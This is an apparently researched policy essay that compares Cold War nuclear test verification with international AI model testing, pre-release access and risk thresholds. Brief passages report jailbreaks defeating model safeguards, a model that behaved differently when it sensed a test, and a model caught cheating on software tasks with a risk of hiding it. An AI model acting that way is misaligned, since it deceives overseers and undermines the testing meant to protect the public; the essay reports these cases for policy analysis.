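Neither country ratified the treaty for sixteen years. The public reason was that the United States could not be sure how large the Soviet explosions were.

A seismologist first averages the magnitude recorded at many stations, then converts it to a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The formula differs between test sites. The rock beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on rock that transmits it well. Richards and Zavales give these relations, in which the yield is in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

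Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

By the second formula, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and report a large violation. American officials had seen this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. They therefore corrected for the difference between sites, and the dispute was about how large the correction should be. British seismologists got lower yields for the Soviet tests than their American colleagues did. Ifft says these "yield wars" went on for years before the Americans accepted that the British were closer to the truth.

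As a remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other data on the geology of its test sites and the true yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements that this data would have improved.

Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit anyway. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because even the weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly. By Timerbaev's count, the Americans had sent 13 formal queries about suspected excesses by 1985, and the Soviets had sent 8. Van der Vink and Paine concluded that the seismic data were consistent with the Soviets having stayed within 150 kilotons throughout.

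Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification was mostly a pretext. President Carter left the treaty unratified because he wanted a complete ban and feared that a fight over the smaller treaty would hinder it. The Reagan administration opposed any further limits, and an unratified treaty with a verification problem prevented discussion of them. Van der Vink and Paine advocated a complete ban, and Paine worked for an environmental group, so their view is unsurprising. But their account explains why the same uncertainty seemed tolerable to one administration and intolerable to the next, which a purely technical account cannot.

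### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Reagan offered instead to negotiate step by step toward further limits and eventually an end to testing, if the Soviets first helped solve the verification problem in the existing treaties. Talks began in November 1987. The Americans wanted to measure yields at the test site, and the Soviets preferred seismic readings. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the two sides had agreed to let each other use either method on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site.

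The experiment then went as follows:

1. In January 1988 delegations visited each other's test sites to plan the work, and in May the foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement.
2. On 17 August the United States set off an explosion in Nevada, called Kearsarge, with a Soviet team present to measure it.
3. On 14 September the Soviet Union did the same at Semipalatinsk, with an American team present.
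4. At both sites the two countries' scientists measured the yield, so they could compare their results and judge how accurate the methods were.

The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a second hole drilled close to the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it travelled upward, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened. That close to a nuclear explosion, the speed of the shock wave depends on the yield. The cable had to be 10 or 15 yards from the blast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests*, whereas seismometers could be many miles away. CORRTEX therefore avoided the uncertainty about how seismic waves travel through the Earth, and scientists could also use its result to calibrate the seismic formula for that site.

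Both sides said they were satisfied. The White House said that the two explosions had shown CORRTEX to be effective and that the Soviets should now accept its routine use, as the administration had wanted from the start (Reagan Library, 1988). The leader of the Soviet team, Viktor Mikhailov, later told a newspaper that the Nevada explosion had reached 180 kilotons. If he was right, the explosion exceeded the limit that the experiment was meant to help enforce. Timerbaev, who recounts this, says the Americans were upset and asked the Soviets not to mention it.

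New verification protocols followed in June 1990. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, they allowed on-site inspection of any test planned to exceed 35 kilotons and use of the cable method for those planned to exceed 50. Each side could also run three seismic stations in the other's territory. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

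By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, on 24 October. The Soviets used their new monitoring rights at two American explosions, but the Americans never had a Soviet explosion to monitor. The further limits that Reagan had promised did not follow either. The Bush administration told the Senate that it would need an implementation period of unspecified length before it could consider any. Progress toward further limits was cut short even though the verification problem had a solution and the Soviet Union still wanted a complete ban.

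### The Group of Scientific Experts and the complete ban

The multilateral work was slower and attracted less attention. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its seismologists, who came from both blocs and from neutral countries, designed a system for sharing seismic data worldwide. They ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in January 1995. The group is the closest case in this history to a network of AI safety institutes, because its members tested their methods together for years with no treaty to enforce.

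The decision to negotiate a complete ban came from politics rather than joint measurement. Gorbachev declared a testing moratorium in October 1991, and Russia kept to it after the Soviet Union dissolved. The US Congress imposed one in 1992, against President Bush's wishes. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened in 1994. The diplomats already had a tested design for the seismic network, which helped them finish in 1996, but the treaty has still not entered into force. Its network has 170 seismic stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary), about the number of land posts that the Geneva experts recommended in 1958, though each of their posts would have been a cluster of instruments.

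### Did measurement make the limits possible?

Many people who took part in joint measurement, and many who write about it, think it led to limits on nuclear testing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the confidence that scientists built at the two test sites with making ratification possible. The 1958 moratorium is better evidence, because the United States offered it one day after the experts reported. Eisenhower's science advisers had been urging a ban since April, but his government had insisted on a technical finding first.

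The order of events mostly supports the view that efforts to limit testing led to joint measurement, rather than the reverse. Governments were already discussing a ban when they convened the experts in 1958, and the Joint Verification Experiment served a treaty that the two countries had signed fourteen years earlier and observed for twelve. Efforts to limit testing also brought in much of the funding for the science. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. An official panel on test-ban monitoring recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the government provided that much. After 1974, interest shifted to yields, and Ringdal and Marshall (1989) observe that the threshold treaty "focused attention on methods for estimating the size of explosions".

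Once a government wanted a limit, measurement affected what happened next. It influenced which tests the 1963 treaty covered, and it removed the stated objection to ratification in 1990. It could also hinder a limit, as it did when opponents used a genuine uncertainty in the Hardtack data as a reason to wait. The Group of Scientific Experts is the best example of measurement work preceding policy, since its members waited almost two decades for governments to want what they had designed. None of the four episodes shows joint measurement making a government want a limit it did not already want.

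### A yield in kilotons and a capability score

Nuclear negotiators had a large advantage over anyone writing a limit on AI capabilities, because an explosion releases a definite amount of energy, whoever measures it. When American and British estimates differed, at least one was wrong, and a cable in a nearby hole could help show which. An AI model's score depends on how testers elicit its capabilities, and there is no independent quantity to check it against. The score is less like yield than like seismic magnitude, which can differ between sites for the same yield. If the United States and the Soviet Union had adopted the magnitude limit of 4.75 in 1960, it would have capped American tests in Nevada at about 10 kilotons and Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk at about 2.5. They could write a fair limit in 1974 because they set it in yield, which meant the same thing at both sites.

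A large nuclear test is also hard to hide, since seismometers in other countries record it whether or not the host cooperates, whereas a developer can train and test an AI model privately. Observers could measure a bomb's yield without learning how it worked, and the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions expressly denied them access to the device or to any information about its construction. Measuring an AI model can itself be sensitive, because, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, testing its knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves information that could leak to the other side. This is a difficulty for the present talks between the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and verification methods safer subjects for rivals to work on together.

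## The joint testing exercises of the international network of AI institutes

The public institutes that test AI models have been comparing their methods without a treaty to enforce, as the seismologists in Geneva did. They began in November 2024, when offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network in San Francisco. The nine countries, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

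The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) calls the members technical organisations and lists four tasks: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. It qualifies each task with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For testing, the members planned to develop common best practices, perhaps through joint exercises. For guidance, they planned shared approaches to interpreting tests, which is the closest the statement comes to a capability threshold.

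The members also issued a statement on risk assessment that week. *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, summarises it as a commitment to a shared scientific basis and to assessments that are transparent and reproducible, among other qualities. None of these qualities sets an acceptable level of risk.

### The new name and the American role

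The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the Network. The trade press noticed that the new name omitted "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British announcement did not explain the omission. It presented testing as a way to build public trust so that people would adopt AI. It did not mention harm, although the founding statement, which also mentioned the benefits of AI, had made minimising harm part of the institutes' purpose.

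The United States was the Network's first chair, and its institute helped to run the first exercise. The United States is not listed among the participants in the next two, although the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources records an American representative at the Network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The United States then hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", and that it takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

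American methods remained in use throughout. The cyber testers in 2025 used CAISI's version of one test set, and the Network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST draft. The United States could therefore stay out of two exercises and still influence how the others tested, and the exercises continued without it. This suggests that a government loses little by leaving joint testing, so the condition that it lose substantially by leaving was not met. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

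### From school arithmetic to AI agents

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could already download. They used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering school arithmetic, keeping to a given text when answering, and general knowledge in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. It accepted this because the pilot was meant to show how institutes could run a test together, not to produce new results. The main lesson, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, was that minor differences in method could change the results.

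Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, published in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains that the institutes wanted to know whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The tasks were conversational, and the highest pass rates were about 99%.

Scores were much lower in the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes tested two unnamed models as agents, one with open weights and one without. A pass meant, roughly, that the agent had handled the task safely. Model A passed 46% of the time on average and Model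 B 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models. The institutes ran each model only once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points could result from just three tasks.

The institutes also used two other models to grade the agents and compared their verdicts with those of human graders. Depending on the language, one judge model's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases and the other's in 23% to 41%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The human graders recognised the request as malicious, but the judge models classed it as benign. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

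Britain led the other part, on cybersecurity. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made Model E perform worse but made little difference to Model F. (The summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reverses the two models.) Using a single temperature would therefore have treated the models unequally, and UK AISI recommends tuning such settings for each model.

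The testers also raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million and got almost no additional successes. UK AISI warned that this result might not hold for more capable models or different tests. The warning was justified: less than a year later, every model that succeeded on The Last Ones used more than 5 million tokens to do so.

### The same tasks in Korea and Singapore

The clearest evidence on comparability comes from a smaller test by the Korean and Singaporean institutes, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The institutes gave agents access to confidential data and had them do routine office work, such as handling refunds or setting up accounts for new employees. They tested whether the agents would leak the data even when nobody attacked them or tried to trick them.

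The test worked as follows:

1. The two institutes designed 11 scenarios together and gave each between 5 and 15 yes-or-no conditions for correct and safe behaviour, such as whether the agent had disclosed a password-like key in any email.
2. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on each of three unnamed models, using its own software. That made 660 runs in all.
3. A fourth model graded the runs, and people checked a tenth of them.

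| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (large, open) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (small, open) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. If the two governments had agreed to approve an agent only if at least half its runs were fully safe, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the setup and in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools.

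Another problem is that weak models can fail before they have a chance to leak anything. In Korea, 82% of the safety conditions for Model C never applied for this reason. Only 47 conditions did apply, and Model C met 60% of them, slightly more than Model B. If a developer made the model more skilled but no more cautious, it might leak more often.

Narrow factual conditions may have helped the judge model. It disagreed with people on safety in 18% of the conditions they checked at both institutes. The two judges in July 2025 disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, though the tasks and models were different. The institutes standardised the tasks and main settings but kept their own servers and prompts, and treated the remaining technical differences as something to learn from.

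### Which linkages appeared

Joint testing created a need for further cooperation, most clearly in translation. The institutes had to translate the tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Machine translation was not reliable enough without human review. Singapore ran the tests and sent the results to its partners, who graded those in the languages they knew. Testing in nine languages required this shared work, and no member had an obvious way to replace it.

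Grading created a similar need. The original instructions to the judge models described only failures, so an agent could behave well and still be marked as failing. The institutes rewrote the instructions to define both a pass and a fail, and discussed what should count as safe. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns this lesson into a rule that evaluators who want to compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. The rule fits Lindberg's definition fairly well, because scores from different graders cannot serve the original goal of comparison.

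The pressure for identical test settings was weaker. The guidance allows evaluators to adapt prompts to each model when they want to find its full ability, provided they document the changes. Evaluators could use documentation as a substitute for identical settings from the start, and Korea and Singapore also relied on it. Even the strong linkages led only to more agreement about measurement.

### What the documents leave out

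The mission statement, the list of agreed practices from February 2026 and the July 2026 guidance contain no shared capability threshold, no clause on consequences and no promise that members will get access to unreleased models. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported that the American and British institutes had tested an Anthropic model together. They did so before its release, but under a separate arrangement between the two members.

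The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, although the founding statement had made this a shared task. It does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents or studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, but says that later work may cover these areas. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after a meeting in Seoul in July, says that agents will come next and does not announce a fourth joint exercise.

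UK AISI reports that the French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to decide in advance what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. A government that followed this advice would be setting its own threshold, but the advice does not include setting one jointly with other governments.

### Politics or immature science?

One explanation is that the institutes chose tasks to avoid political questions, though no member has said so. The pilot fits this well, since it tested a public model on arithmetic and general knowledge. In later exercises, the institutes withheld the models' names, which let them avoid publicly judging any company. But a pilot also needs simple tasks, and the 2025 exercise included hacking, which is of obvious interest to security agencies. Ten institutes also have a practical reason not to circulate the most dangerous tests.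 UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute recommends withholding sensitive details of weapons and cyber tests.

The alternative explanation is that the science was too immature to support thresholds, and the results from Korea and Singapore are strong evidence for this. Outside evaluators and AI companies still had a similar complaint in September 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, doubts that test results reveal much beyond the conditions tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says tests become less accurate as systems become more complex.

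Immature science is a good reason not to agree on an exact score, but governments could still promise to warn each other about an alarming result or to share access to a model before release. In Seoul in May 2024, when the science was no better, several had already promised to work on shared risk thresholds. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set a limit on the yield of nuclear tests before they agreed on how to estimate yields.

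The institutes' mandate explains these gaps better than deliberate avoidance does. Their governments asked them for comparable methods, which they can supply without deciding what anyone should do about a dangerous model. The founding statement already lacked thresholds, so neither the new name nor the later American emphasis on national interests can explain their absence. Deliberate avoidance would be more plausible if the institutes could reproduce each other's scores and their guidance still didn't cover how to interpret them.

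## Who may test models before release

The Network's members can share test questions and grading rules with each other, but only a developer can supply an unreleased model. Britain and the United States therefore negotiated access company by company. Between 2024 and late 2026, American testers gained access to more companies' models, often with fewer safeguards in place. In June 2026 the US government also forced a company to withdraw two models it had already released, a power it had under export law but not under any testing agreement.

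### Why testers want earlier and deeper access

If testers receive a model only on the day of its release, any warning they give comes after people have started using it. The company can still add filters or switch the model off, unless it has published the weights.

Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a model's filters refuse 90 of 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves half of the ten that get through, for a score of 5%. With the filters off, it might solve half of all the tasks and score 50%. The lower score describes what an ordinary customer can do with the model, and the higher one what a thief with the weights could do. To measure both, testers need a version of the model that the public never gets. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Google DeepMind as giving outside groups the ability to "turn down or turn off safety filters". By May 2026, according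 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers frequently gave models with reduced safeguards or none to CAISI.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with detecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Outside testers cannot repeat that experiment if they can only send prompts.

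Testers who see only a model's final answers may also mistake cheating for skill. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR also saw a risk that later models would hide their cheating better.

Governments that only want comparable scores can do without this access.

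### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

UK AISI tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That summer the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic* (2024).

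The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They ran the full set of tasks only after trying a small practice set, reading through the results, and fixing any prompts or software that had limited the model's performance.

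The testers did this work during "a limited period of access" and did not say how many days it lasted. They warned that users would probably find ways to get better results from the model and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. They had also spent much less on the tasks than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may have understated what the model could do.

The biology results depended on which tools testers could give the model. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings.

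NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, worked in most cases against the built-in protections that US AISI tested. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the results raised "alarming questions". The institutes had shown Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, but the public did not see the results until the institutes published their report on 19 November.

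The December 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on the day of release, mentioned that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but left out their results.

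Neither institute could block a release. In the Sonnet report, they declined to give an opinion on whether the model should be released, and warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the institutes test their models, but had made no promises about what they would do if the institutes found something dangerous.

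### More companies and a 30-day window

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. NIST said the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could still ignore what the testers found.

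On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They must also decide what level of ability brings a model under the scheme, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Crossing this capability threshold leads only to an invitation to share the model.

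The order also cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

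*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September, when a coalition letter posted by ARI (2026) asked Trump to release it. British officials may have seen the framework privately, but an ally that had not seen it could not tell whether its own threshold matched the American one.

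In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the American center, now called CAISSI, were answering informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Access to models had grown since 2024, but the public was learning less about what American testers found.

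Britain's institute also depends on agreements with companies. It helped to test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the launch in June 2026. It later tested OpenAI's models, with their safeguards disabled, on the Zero Energy range, so it too gets versions that ordinary customers do not.

### When companies test each other

Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so the other could complete the tests. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

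The exercise tested models that were already public, so it could not affect the decision to release them. It did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched three weeks before the findings appeared. Rivals also have commercial reasons to limit access to their models. Earlier that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of use, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

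A test by another company had much larger consequences in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) give this sequence of events:

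- **9 June:** Anthropic released both models. In the preceding weeks the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.
- **12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.
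- **26 June:** The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order, and calls the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

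The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which makes the government's case hard to assess.

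Anthropic resolved the issue by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

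The testers who had examined Fable before its release had looked for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and had not found one. The government then acted on a narrow jailbreak. No agreed standard said how bad a jailbreak had to be before a government should step in. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun to draft one, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

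1. how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily other people can find it.

This looks like functional spillover among companies, since safeguard tests cannot guide a response unless responders can agree on how serious a failure is. The draft scale would measure the severity of a jailbreak, but it would not limit a model's capabilities.

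The suspension, which Washington imposed alone, did not limit Fable's capabilities either. Anthropic got Fable back on the market by improving a filter, and the underlying model stayed as capable as before. The order's terms would have let American citizens keep using it throughout. But they also covered the British testers who had helped examine Fable before its launch, so a government that was supposedly a partner in testing lost access along with everyone else.

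The suspension may still have changed how voluntary the other arrangements are. On 26 June OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of trusted partners, because the government had asked for a staggered release. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as the Center for AI Safety reports. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In his notice withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that "a license is no longer required" to export either model. Anthropic had therefore needed a licence for 18 days, even though the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing scheme ten days before the suspension. The two are legally compatible, because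 the disclaimer covered only the order itself and left existing export law unchanged.

Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government more. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would provide expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the government's testers, and set aside computing power for the testing. It also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

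### The outside auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

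The outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so two companies could pass their audits with very different tests.

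On 3 December the administration met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI had already signed up four outside evaluators, some of whom would work inside the company, and said that this supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators could receive training data, source code and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needed. This is much deeper access than being able to send prompts. But if the auditor objects, the company itself must still fix the problem, under the supervision of its own board.

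### Did testing bring the access, and could testers refuse?

Deeper access fits functional spillover fairly well. Testers cannot measure a model's full ability while its filters block their questions, and NIST linked the models with reduced safeguards to the need for thorough evaluation. The two institutes also said in 2024 that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. Both are statements on record that testing would fall short without better access, which is the kind of evidence the theory needs.

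The evidence that joint testing led to the 30-day window is weaker. Anthropic says that by the end of June it had worked with the US government for about ten weeks on the approach behind that month's order. That work would have begun in late April, shortly after Claude Mythos Preview first completed a simulated attack on a whole company network. Such a jump in ability would probably have alarmed the US government even if it had never tested a model with Britain, which is Moravcsik's objection again. The cut from 90 days to 30 also suggests that the length did not depend only on how much time testers could use.

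In 2024, two governments tested the same unreleased models and published their findings together. The 2026 order gives American agencies early access to models, which they test against a classified benchmark. The agencies do not have to share that access or the results with allies. CAISI and UK AISI still tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but only after Moonshot had released it.

None of these American or British testing arrangements has given the testers the right to block a release. The closest thing to it was the export order, which the Commerce Department issued after the release without published criteria. A company that has seen it used may find it hard to refuse a government request to delay a model, but that depends on who is in office and how far they are prepared to go. The European Commission has legal powers over models on the EU market, but these come from legislation, and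 no joint test led to them.

A bill before Congress would come closer to creating a real veto. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer could generally deploy it only after following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Only the United States would hold this veto, so a British finding that a model was dangerous would count only if American officials adopted it.

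## The shared risk thresholds promised in Seoul

If Britain and the United States shared a risk threshold, a British finding that a model had crossed it would also matter to the US government. Both governments promised to work on shared thresholds in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul, the second in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park the previous November. Companies and ministers signed separate texts at the summit, a day apart, and the companies promised more.

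### What the companies and the ministers signed

On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that signed them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

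Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows a company to define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

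The clause is not a capability limit, since adequate safeguards satisfy it, and each company judges its own safeguards.

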